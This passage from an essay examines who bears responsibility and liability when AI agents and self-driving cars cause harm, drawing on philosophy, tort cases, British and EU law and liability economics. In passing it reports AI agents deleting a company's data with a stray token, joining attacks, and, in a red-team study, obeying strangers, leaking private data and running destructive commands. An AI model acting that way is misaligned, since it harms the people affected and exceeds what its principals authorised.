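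Kaiserman applies the same reasoning to a person whose act somebody else has set up. A villain sends a trolley towards ten people, knowing that a bystander will divert it onto a track where it will kill one man, whom the villain wants dead. Some philosophers say that responsibility for the man's death shifts from the bystander to the villain. Kaiserman thinks the bystander is responsible for the death whether the villain sent the trolley or it ran away by accident, because she has the same reason to divert it in both cases, though she may deserve praise for it. If the villain had hypnotised her into pulling the lever, she would not be responsible, but only because she wouldn't have been responding to reasons at all.

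If Kaiserman is right, an AI agent that cannot deserve blame can still be a partial cause of a harm, like the gun on the shelf, and the people involved may be less responsible for the outcome. If some future agent could deserve blame, it would be one more culprit, but the people would deserve as much blame as before. So developers or users don't help their case by showing that the AI was to blame, though they might by showing that their own conduct was not enough to cause the harm.

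That may be hard to show. PocketOS left a powerful token in an ordinary file. Whether this was enough to cause the deletion depends on whether the agent's search for a token was a normal circumstance or a separate cause. "Normal" can mean usual or proper, and Kaiserman suggests that we tend to treat something as background if it is normal in either sense. Using a stray token to delete a company's data will never be proper. But the more often agents do this, the more usual it becomes, and the harder it will be for the next company that leaves a token lying around to say that the agent was a separate cause.

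### Everyone who owes an answer

Explaining a harm partly by what an AI did doesn't reduce how much of it can be explained by what people did. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harms done by AI leave too many people responsible rather than too few. He uses "responsibility" to mean a duty to answer for a harm. Anyone who caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it has this duty, even if they did nothing wrong.

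Kiener borrows an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of him to tell the parents that this was bad luck and had nothing to do with him. They can reasonably expect him to acknowledge his part, explain what care he took, and perhaps apologise. If the lorry had driven itself, the engineers who wrote its software, the team that tested it, the designers of its warning signals and the person using it might all owe the parents a similar answer.

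One person's answer doesn't replace another's. For example, the tester can't explain why the user ignored a warning. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is coping in practice with so many people who have to answer for a harm. That seems right, since 50 short statements may help grieving parents less than one person who takes the trouble to find out what happened.

### Who pays the AI's share

Compensation does have a fixed total, because the payments should add up to what the victim lost. If one defendant pays less, either another pays more or the victim isn't fully compensated.

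Suppose a hotel in California tells an AI agent to cut its heating bill. The agent turns off the ventilation around a gas boiler, and carbon monoxide leaves a guest with lasting injuries. The guest sues the agent's developer and its user, the hotel, for negligence. The jury awards $600,000 for medical bills and lost earnings (economic damages) and $400,000 for pain and distress (non-economic damages). It assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 30% to the hotel and 20% to "the AI".

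The guest can collect the whole $600,000 from either defendant. But under Civil Code section 1431.2, which California's voters adopted in 1986, each defendant owes only its own percentage of the non-economic damages, so nobody pays the AI's percentage.

| | The AI has a 20% share | The AI has no share |
|---|---|---|
| Economic damages, from either defendant | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Non-economic damages from the developer | $200,000 | $250,000 |
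| Non-economic damages from the hotel | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Total for the guest | $920,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last column is based on shares of 62.5% for the developer and 37.5% for the hotel, assuming the jury keeps their fault in the same proportion. Giving the AI a share therefore saves the developer $50,000 and the hotel $30,000, and the guest receives $80,000 less.

The rule matters less for most of the damage AI agents have done so far. The car rental businesses that relied on PocketOS lost trade and time. These are economic losses, so in California the businesses could collect the full amount from any company at fault. Victims can recover less in other states, such as Arizona, where defendants generally owe only their own percentage of all the damages. Assigning a share of the fault to the AI there would cost the hotel guest $200,000.

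### The grape harvester and the cigarettes

Giving part of the fault to an AI, which can't pay, would resemble a result that California's Supreme Court has approved. Mark DaFonte was 15 and on his second day at a ranch when he tried to clean a grape harvester by hand and its conveyor belt pulled in his arm. He sued the manufacturer, Up-Right. The jury set Up-Right's fault at 40%, the ranch's at 45% and DaFonte's own at 15%. He couldn't sue the ranch, because an employer's only liability for an accident at work is workers' compensation, which in his case came to $23,676.

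Justice Baxter's opinion in *DaFonte v. Up-Right, Inc.* (1992) held that the ranch's share of fault still reduced what Up-Right owed. The jury had put DaFonte's non-economic damages at $300,000, and Up-Right did not have to pay the $135,000 that matched the ranch's share. The court accepted that the victim alone now bears the risk that a responsible party won't pay for this kind of loss.

A defendant could cite this case in favour of giving an AI a share of the fault, since the AI can't pay either. But the court limited the rule five years later. Harvey Richards, a shipyard worker and longtime smoker, sued asbestos manufacturers over damage to his lungs. One of them, Owens-Illinois, wanted the jury to assign some of the fault to tobacco companies. In *Richards v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997), Baxter wrote for the court that the jury could not, because under a California law tobacco companies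 had no legal fault for this kind of harm. The ranch, by contrast, had done wrong but was immune from suit.

An AI agent is more like the tobacco companies, because software can't commit a civil wrong. The Judicial Council of California's *Civil Jury Instructions* (2022) also make it hard to assign an AI a share of the fault. A defendant who blames somebody outside the case has to prove that the other party was negligent or otherwise at fault, and jurors assign percentages only to a "person", which can mean an individual or a business. An AI is neither, which gives courts another reason not to treat it as an "entity" under California's ban on the autonomy defence.

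The guest would probably still be paid in full even if a court compared the AI to an employee or a product. An employer who is liable only because of an employee's wrong can't use section 1431.2 to reduce what it owes, so if the agent counted as the hotel's employee, the hotel would have to pay the agent's $80,000 as well as its own share. If the guest claimed that the agent was a defective product, the Judicial Council's *CACI No. 1207B* (2017) would prevent the companies that supplied it from reducing their liability by blaming each other, and presumably they couldn't blame the product either. The guest would lose the $80,000 only if the court treated the AI as an independent wrongdoer, which current law gives it no good reason to do.

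Some theorists would accept a shortfall for a different reason. In *Partial Liability*, Kaiserman (2017) argues that defendants should pay only to the degree that their wrongdoing contributed to causing the loss. If a freak power surge had contributed a fifth of the cause in the hotel case, the guest might have to bear a fifth of the loss. This is fair to defendants but hard on a victim who did nothing wrong. The principle also may not help the developer in the hotel case, because the agent's decision to turn off the ventilation, unlike the power surge, is something the developer should have prevented.

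### Companies as a model for responsible machines

An AI might one day be able to bear some of the blame itself. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares AI systems with companies, which also pursue goals and can do harm for which no individual seems fully responsible. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the whole company was sloppy, but prosecutions of its employees failed, partly because poor internal communication made it hard to prove that they knew of earlier incidents.

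List thinks the solution in such cases is to hold the company itself responsible, in addition to any employees who deserve blame. He suggests similar reasoning could apply to AI. People are responsible for what a system does only if they knowingly operated it, authorised its use or designed it, and all of them may have been careful. List doesn't think unpredictability alone excuses them. But if the system does something a human would be responsible for, and the people involved together seem to bear too little responsibility for the harm, he thinks the AI might have to bear some itself.

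List comes close to assuming a fixed total, because he treats each harm as requiring a certain amount of responsibility and asks who will supply the rest. If Zimmerman is right, there is no such amount. List can reply that he is only comparing the case with one in which a human did the same thing. Even so, the AI's responsibility would be added to what people already have, so his view doesn't reduce the responsibility of companies.

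The comparison with companies also has a weakness. The ferry company could have understood, through its staff, why open doors were dangerous, and it could have rewritten its procedures and paid compensation. Current AI agents own nothing, and there is little evidence that they grasp moral reasons in the way responsibility would require. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within its task, the reminder lost much of its effect within three steps. List claims only that AI systems might qualify as responsible agents "under certain conditions", and no current system clearly meets them.

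According to *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List's paper, List wants regulators for now to allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it is designed to be moral or if somebody has agreed to take on the liability. The reply objects that moral AI is too much to demand at present, and that transferring liability is plausible only if there are independent reasons to hold the group that accepts it responsible. If such reasons exist, it is hard to see what making the AI responsible first would add.

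### A purse for the machine

An AI agent can carry a share of the liability without being a moral agent. Alexander and colleagues distinguish human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they are, from companies, which are persons only because the law makes them so. A legislature could likewise give an AI agent legal personhood even if everyone agreed that it deserved no blame. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

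An electronic person would need money, and the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has suggested a digital peculium for AI, modelled on Roman law. Roman slaves could own nothing, but many masters let them trade with a fund called a peculium. Anyone the slave failed to pay could sue the master, but normally only for what the fund held plus any profit the master had made from the deal. The master could first deduct from the fund what the slave owed him. If he had ordered the deal himself, he had to pay in full.

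The Roman fund suited merchants, who could ask how much it held before they traded with the slave. It didn't cover people the slave injured, who had to rely on noxal surrender. Anyone hurt by an AI agent is more like these victims than like the merchants. A hotel guest, for example, has no chance to check the finances of the software that runs the boiler.

Whether a fund would help the guest depends on what it replaces. Suppose the hotel's agent had a fund of $100,000. If that were the most anyone could claim, the guest would lose $900,000. If the fund paid only what the developer and the hotel didn't owe, it would cover the missing $80,000. The second version is a decent idea, but it doesn't require the agent to be a legal person, because the hotel could buy insurance that did the same.

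Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised the main objection to AI personhood in 2017. They warned that people would use electronic persons to shield themselves from liability, leaving victims to sue a machine that owns nothing and that no court can meaningfully punish. Diamantis's later proposal to treat algorithms as employees would, by contrast, make the company liable.

The objection is very strong against any scheme in which the AI's liability replaces its owner's. It is weaker if the owner remains fully liable and the AI is only an extra source of money, but a legislature that adopted such a scheme might come under pressure to let the AI's liability replace the owner's. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, which prevents owners from shifting liability to the AI itself. These laws don't stop a company from running its agents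 through an ordinary subsidiary with few assets, and they don't settle who pays when an agent has no owner.

### Agents that outlive their owners

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues imagine an AI that earns enough to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it harms someone. By then, there may be nobody left who could escape responsibility by blaming the AI.

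They propose giving such an agent only the parts of legal personhood that solve the problem, and compare it to a ship. When a ship causes damage and its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies, maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can have the ship arrested and sold to pay the claim. They suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

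Alexander and colleagues argue instead that this kind of lawsuit gives a court power over property whose owner is absent or unknown, without making the ship a person or holding it responsible. American courts have also used it against casks of wine. If this reading is right, a court might be able to seize an ownerless AI agent's money without deciding that the agent is a person.

On either reading, the victim can recover only what can be seized. A ship is valuable and can be in only one port at a time, but an agent's account may be empty, and someone may have copied its software to another country. Courts might do better to look first for people still connected to the agent, such as the owner's heirs or the company that rents it servers. The heirs may have inherited its earnings, and the server company can at least switch it off once it knows what the agent is doing.

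Early in 2026, fully independent agents still seemed some way off. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents around the clock with their own email accounts and almost unlimited control of their computers. The agents often got stuck, and they usually asked for instructions even when told to act on their own. But agents have improved quickly since then, and a living owner can also be out of reach. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, for example, was anonymous.

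### Harm from several agents at once

Shapira and colleagues let 20 researchers spend two weeks trying to make their agents misbehave. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information or ran destructive commands. Unsafe practices also spread from one agent to another. When that happens, both agents' owners, the company that supplied the model and the person who gave the bad instruction may all have contributed to the harm.

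One person or company can still be responsible for harm caused by many agents. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI was running all of them, so their number didn't divide its responsibility. When the agents belong to different people, each owner's blame depends on what that owner knew and did. Giving an agent far too much access is just as careless when another owner does the same.

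Blame is harder to assign when the fault lies in how AI agents interact. For example, a clinic's ordering agent and a supplier's delivery agent might each adjust their plans to suit the other. Every change is reasonable, but after a few hundred changes the clinic has no insulin. Both agents passed every test their owners ran, because the problem appears only when they are connected. If either owner could have foreseen this kind of problem, that owner was careless to connect the agents without testing them together or setting a minimum stock. If neither could, the patients may have no claim in negligence, just as they wouldn't if two careful human clerks had caused the same shortage.

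Unlike an AI, an unidentified owner can also reduce what a victim recovers, because California's jury instructions let a defendant blame an absent wrongdoer by description rather than by name. Suppose the hotel's agent turned off the ventilation because someone else had carelessly let their own agent send it false temperature readings, and the jury gives that unknown person 20% of the fault. The guest is again $80,000 short, and this time *DaFonte* supports the result, because the missing person is a human who did something wrong. Making the AI a legal person would not help the guest recover this money unless the AI had money of its own. A register linking each agent to its owner, as number plates do for cars, would at least give the guest someone to sue.

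## Shifting responsibility from users to companies

When nobody can trace an agent's owner, the victim has no one to sue. In other cases, a person is easy to find and blame but had little control over the machine. That person has a good case for bearing less responsibility, especially if a company with more control takes it on. Laws about self-driving cars offer the best examples because they have to specify who counts as the driver when the car is driving itself.

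### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when many automated systems fail, the nearest human operator takes the blame. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. These operators often had very little control, even though blame is supposed to depend on it.

One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't work without them, so it disconnected, and the pilots had to fly without the protections that normally stop them from stalling the plane. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot began to correct the mistake,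 the warning came back on.

American news reports mostly blamed the pilots. Some mentioned further down that Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

Elish traces part of the problem to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet decades of research show that people are bad at taking over in an emergency, because their attention drifts and their skills fade while a machine does the work.

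Elish mainly studies how newspapers and official reports assigned blame, which can't establish how much blame the operators deserved. The Air France pilots made a basic error with plenty of height left to recover. Their lack of practice makes the error easier to forgive, but it mostly shows that accounts of the crash should have included other people too. In the Therac-25 case, the operators could not have known that the radiation machine had malfunctioned. Investigators had already found the manufacturer at fault by the time the press took an interest, and the operators escaped blame.

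### The safety driver in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Video from inside the car showed her looking down until just before the impact, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone.

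The car had also failed. America's National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The software classified her by turns as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, because Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crossing. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Elish reports would probably have stopped the car in time. A few months before the crash, Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one.

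Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault, and the company settled with Herzberg's family in less than two weeks. A county prosecutor decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, Uber's employee, with negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

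Vasquez, the safety driver, deserved some blame, because her job was to watch the road and the car's autonomy gave her no reason to look away. But Uber chose to rely on one bored person to prevent a crash, and it disabled the automatic emergency braking that might have compensated for her inattention. Her guilt did not reduce Uber's, because responsibility isn't a fixed total. An operator can still become a "moral crumple zone" that shields the company, because people tend to stop looking for others to blame once they have found a culprit.

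### Britain's user-in-charge

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in advance when the person in the driver's seat stops being the driver and becomes the "user-in-charge". That person must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it, and the vehicle must be driving itself with a feature that the government has authorised for this purpose.

A user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle is driven, such as when the car speeds through roadworks or runs a red light on its own. This protection continues for a while after they take back control. If the car hands over when it is already going too fast to stop at a junction, the Act provides that the person is not liable for the result unless their driving after the handover falls below the standard of a careful and competent driver.

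Other duties stay with the user. The immunity covers how the vehicle is driven, not the driver's condition or qualifications, so it remains an offence to sit in the driver's seat drunk or without a licence. The user must also respond when the car signals them to take over. If they haven't taken over when the time allowed runs out, they lose the immunity.

A company takes on the responsibility that the user gives up. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably the carmaker or the software developer, which is responsible for how the vehicle drives and is named on a public register. Vehicles that can travel without a user-in-charge, such as empty taxis, also need a licensed operator to oversee them.

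Regulators can fine the company, order it to put things right, or withdraw the authorisation, but the company does not commit the driving offence in the user's place. Under a British law of 2018, the insurer must compensate people injured by an automated vehicle while it is driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The user's immunity therefore covers blame and punishment and does not reduce victims' compensation.

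None of this would be fair if the vehicles did not have to be authorised. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" by itself, and the safety standard requires it to do at least as well as careful and competent human drivers. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government must also specify how people turn the feature on and off and the places and circumstances it is meant for. A person deciding whether to look away from the road can rely on all this without knowing how the software works. The Act also protects someone who relied on an authorisation that the government later withdrew.

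The immunity is not yet in force. The Act became law in May 2024, and the government has been aiming to implement all of it in the second half of 2027. Until then, a British driver who lets the car steer still has a driver's legal responsibilities.

### Tickets for cars without drivers

California has had to decide how to enforce traffic law when a car has no driver to hold responsible. In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn and found no one inside to ticket. Since July 2026, officers in the state have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. The notice carries no fine, but the manufacturer must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which grants the permits that driverless cars need.

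An order restricting where a company's cars can drive is a more serious threat than a few hundred dollars in fines. In November 2026, the California DMV ordered Waymo's driverless cars off the state's freeways after a series of traffic violations. *Frontier AI Wants Autonomy. California Wants Accountability* (Lansing, 2026) reports that Waymo then withdrew its cars from highways in its other markets too, which somewhat hurt its airport service.

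California is less generous than Britain to people in the driver's seat. Its vehicle code defines the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in that seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the technology to engage. A safety driver like Vasquez would still be the operator there. But passengers in the back of a Waymo choose only where to go, like taxi passengers, who wouldn't be fined for their driver's U-turn.

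### Benavides v Tesla

Most cars with some self-driving ability fall between these cases. Their software steers and brakes, but the company tells the driver to stay alert and take over when necessary. Elish notes that in 2015, Elon Musk described a new version of Tesla's steering software as almost good enough for hands-free driving, then insisted that drivers keep their hands on the wheel.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside it. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured.

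Tesla argued that McGee was to blame. It had also blamed the driver in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, where the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared the company. *Benavides v Tesla* was the first such case in which the victim was a third party, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Judge Beth Bloom let the main claims go to a jury, which in August 2025 assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

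Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* puts the verdict at $329 million. About $129 million was compensation, of which Tesla owed 33%. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) divides that share into $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The other $200 million was punitive damages, which Tesla has to pay alone.

The plaintiffs said the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braking for obstacles outside its lane. In *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports Tesla's appeal, arguing that none of these was standard in 2019 and that the third might have made cars brake for hazards that weren't there. The Chamber also points out that McGee had his foot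 on the accelerator, which overrode the car's controls.

The Chamber represents businesses that fear similar verdicts, but it makes a good point about the accelerator. A driver who presses the pedal controls the car's speed in a way the Air France pilots never controlled their plane, so McGee is a poor example of a moral crumple zone. Still, he told the jury he had trusted the car to brake for anything in front of it. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, he might have left the phone on the floor. The jury could reasonably think that Tesla had encouraged his inattention and done too little to limit it.

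The jury still held McGee responsible, and his share of the fault reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. But the jury rejected the idea that his carelessness cleared the company of responsibility. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes this as a warning that blaming the driver may no longer work with juries.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla has appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would be roughly $128 million. The court doesn't appear to have ruled yet.

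### Whom people blame

Psychologists had predicted that juries would blame the machine too little. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Two drivers, each either a human or a machine, shared control of the car. One drove, and the other could step in.

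"Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" found that when only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, the machine got less of the blame. The paper warns that juries might treat faulty automated systems too leniently, and suggests that national safety rules may be needed.

Those answers date from a time when very few people had been in a driverless car, and later studies point the other way. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, even in situations that were harder for the vehicles. In *Public perception and autonomous vehicle liability* (De Freitas et al., 2025), people considered accidents that were another driver's fault. They still held the automated car's maker more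 liable than the maker of an ordinary car, because they imagined ways the automated car could have avoided the crash.

The results may be compatible, since no human shared the driving in the later studies. Perhaps people blame a machine less when a careless human is also driving. If so, a company can protect itself from blame by keeping someone in the driver's seat, even if that person does little to prevent accidents, as in Elish's crumple zone. This is also a reason not to base responsibility on public opinion, since the same software could attract more or less blame depending on who else was driving.

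### Products that learn after the sale

European law is about to make it much harder for companies to blame the user or what the machine learned after its release. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, makes manufacturers strictly liable when a defective product injures someone, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that companies first sell or put into use from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

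A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. When judges decide this, they must consider how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects the product. Matthias's robot pet, which taught itself to gallop and ran into a child, would be a good test. Its manufacturer might once have argued that the pet was safe when it left the factory and became defective in the customer's home.

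That defence still exists, but a manufacturer can't use it for a defect in software that is within its control, and being able to supply updates counts as control. If the manufacturer could have sent the pet an update over the internet, it can't avoid responsibility by arguing that the gallop came later. It is also responsible for failing to supply an update needed to keep the pet safe. If it could no longer update the pet or approve changes to it, the defence might succeed.

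Manufacturers can also escape liability by proving that, given the state of science, nobody could have discovered the defect. They used to be judged by what was discoverable when the product went on sale. Under the new rules, they can also be judged by what became discoverable later, while the product was still within their control. A manufacturer that keeps control of its software can therefore be liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered at release. Member states can disallow this defence for certain products.

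Complexity may now put the company at a disadvantage too. A claimant normally has to prove the defect and its connection to the harm. But if the technology makes this excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume the defect unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer who testifies that nobody can fully explain what its model does would help the claimant show that proof is excessively difficult.

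Under the directive, unlike Florida law, a manufacturer's liability to the victim doesn't shrink because someone else, such as a careless user, contributed to the harm. If a European court found a car like McGee's defective, the victims could claim their whole loss from the manufacturer, since they had done nothing wrong. The manufacturer could then try to recover part of it from the driver under national law. This would shift the risk that the driver can't pay from the victims to the company, while the driver could still be held at fault.

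AI agents fall under the same rules. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand counts as the manufacturer, even if someone else built it. No contract can remove the company's liability to the person harmed, so a clause like Anysphere's, which leaves all the risk with the user, would not defeat a valid claim.

But many harms fall outside the directive. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely professional, or the loss of data that they don't use for work. A family may have a claim if an agent wipes their photographs, but PocketOS and the rental businesses would not, because they are companies and lost business records.

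Harm during testing may be another gap. A manufacturer isn't liable under the directive if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into use. OpenAI would probably use this defence for the experimental models that attacked Hugging Face, though Hugging Face couldn't claim anyway because it is a company. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) described how incidents with AI agents, including some during tests, had revived the argument about who should be held responsible for them.

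The European Parliament debated the matter that month. Socialists and Greens wanted a new liability law, and the Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak wanted it to cover testing and development. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member, replied that the EU's existing AI Act was enough. But the AI Act mostly regulates how companies make and supply AI systems, and a family with a claim needs a rule about who pays.

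### Users who grant access

Someone who gives a job to a general-purpose AI agent controls more than a passenger in a driverless taxi does. Both set a goal and let the machine work out how to reach it, but the agent's user also decides what it can access, and may change that several times a day.

Britain's solution depends on conditions that AI agents don't meet. A car either is or isn't driving itself, whereas an agent's user may write half an email, let the agent finish it, and correct the result. A regulator can test a car against a careful and competent driver on a motorway in daylight. Nobody has set a standard for an assistant that might do accounts and then rewrite a website, and no authority has certified that its user may safely stop watching. As Lansing notes, AI companies face much less oversight than companies whose cars use public roads.

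That is a good reason not to copy the immunity in full. A user who could give an agent every password in the office and be liable for nothing would have little reason to be careful, and there would be no registered company to take on the liability. But it doesn't justify leaving all the responsibility with the user, which would repeat the mistake made in Tempe.

Approval buttons are the most likely new crumple zone. Suppose an agent asks an office manager to approve 300 commands in a morning, most of them in code that she can't read. She approves the first 200, which are harmless, and then the next, which deletes the customer records. The developer can then say that a human authorised the deletion, although she could see less of the danger than Vasquez could have seen through the windscreen. Her approval should count against her only if the request included information she could act on, such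 as a warning that the command would permanently delete 4,000 records.

Payments raise the same problem with more money at stake. American Banker's *Why JPMorgan Payments has been 'pretty quiet' on agentic commerce* reports that JPMorgan was unsure whether the customer, the shop or the bank would be liable if an agent bought the wrong thing. By 13 October 2026, according to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase had warned that customers who gave an agent their login details would bear any losses. The new directive won't help those customers, because it doesn't cover money that an agent simply loses or spends.

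The bank has a point, since it didn't choose the agent and can't control who has its customers' passwords. But the warning leaves out the company that designed the agent to use them. If the agent misreads a bill and pays £4,000 instead of £40, the customer has only used the product as its maker intended. The maker could have set a spending limit or required confirmation for large payments, so it seems the better candidate to bear the loss. A customer who had switched off such a limit after a clear warning would have a much weaker complaint.

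For narrow jobs, something close to the British rule could work. An agent that only files tax returns can be held to the standard of a careful and competent accountant. A regulator could authorise it for employees with one salary and no foreign income, and its supplier could register and accept responsibility for mistakes in the returns it files. The user would still have to give the agent honest figures and answer its questions, much as a user-in-charge has to stay sober and take the wheel when asked. Within those limits, the user would be responsible for less as the agent did more by itself.

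Without a regulator, a supplier could make the same promise in a contract, but the terms usually do the opposite. Courts can still consider what the supplier encouraged people to do. A company that advertises an agent as able to work unattended all night should not be able to reduce its share of the fault by showing that the customer wasn't supervising it.

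## How lighter liability changes behaviour

Companies decide how closely to watch their agents before an accident happens, so a company that expects to owe less in damages if nobody was watching has less reason to pay for supervision. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a financial reason to look for risks, test for them and build protections before releasing a system. This incentive matters more in the United States because, according to Stanciuc, the White House would rather rely on lawsuits than on new rules to keep AI safe.

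The argument is about preventing future accidents, so it can apply even to a company that deserves little blame for a past one.

### One firm and one supervisor

Suppose a firm runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 million of damage to other people. The expected harm is $100,000 a year. For $30,000 a year, the firm can have an employee supervise the agent, which lowers the chance to 0.4% and the expected harm to $40,000.

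The total cost is $70,000 with supervision ($30,000 for the supervisor and $40,000 of expected harm) and $100,000 without it. If the firm has to pay for all the harm, it bears the total cost either way, so it chooses to supervise.

Now suppose courts halve the firm's liability for harm the agent causes unsupervised, because the agent was acting autonomously. Supervision still costs the firm 70, but leaving the agent alone now costs it only 50, so it dismisses the supervisor. The firm saves 20, but the total cost rises from 70 to 100, and the victims bear 50 of that.

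Any discount for autonomy over 30% would make the firm stop supervising. If courts instead halved its liability for supervised and unsupervised acts alike, the firm would pay 50 either way and have no reason to prefer either. A discount for autonomy does more damage than a general discount of the same size because the firm qualifies for it by not supervising.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the general version of the model in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Let *x* be what a firm spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm. The best level of care for society minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. Under strict liability the firm pays exactly that sum, so it chooses that level. If it pays only a fraction *s* of the harm, it tries to minimise *x* + *sp*(*x*)*h* instead and tends to spend too little on care.

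The model assumes that the firm knows these chances, cares only about money and can afford to pay. It also assumes that every victim sues and recovers the full loss, that lawsuits cost nothing, and that victims can't protect themselves, for example by keeping backups.

Changing the assumptions can change the result. Suppose bad publicity after an accident would drive away customers, at an expected cost to the firm of 50 a year without supervision and 20 with it. The firm would then keep the supervisor even after the discount, since supervising would cost it 90 and not supervising would cost 100. But if victims can trace only half the accidents to the firm, its liability is already too low before any court reduces it. Shavell's remedy is to double the damages in the cases victims do trace.

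### Care and activity

If courts instead apply negligence and expect a careful firm to supervise, a firm that supervises pays 30 for the supervisor and nothing for the accidents that still happen.

| Rule | Firm's cost with supervision | Firm's cost without it | Total cost of what it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Strict liability, halved for unsupervised acts | 70 | 50 | 100 |
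| Negligence | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| Negligence, halved for unsupervised acts | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The last row shows that under negligence, the firm keeps its supervisor even if courts halve its liability, because supervising frees it from liability altogether. It would drop the supervisor only if the discount were more than 70%. The economic case against a modest discount is therefore much weaker under negligence, the usual rule for accidents, than under strict liability.

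However, negligence works this well only if courts can tell how careful the firm was. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror, which a court can rarely find out. A court could easily establish that the firm employed a supervisor, but not whether he read the agent's alerts or just dismissed them. Strict liability gives the firm a reason to make sure he reads them too, because the firm pays for the accident either way.

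Negligence also leaves the remaining 40 of expected harm with the victims. Shavell (1980) explained why this matters in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* by separating how carefully people do something from how much of it they do, since a driver can drive slowly and still make too many trips.

Suppose the firm could run up to five agents, worth 120, 90, 60, 40 and 20 a year, each with its own supervisor. Each agent costs 30 to supervise and still does 40 of expected harm, so only the first two are worth their total cost of 70. Under strict liability, the firm pays for both supervision and harm, so it runs only those two. Under negligence, it pays only for supervision as long as it supervises the agents properly, so it runs four, even though the third and fourth are worth less than their total cost.

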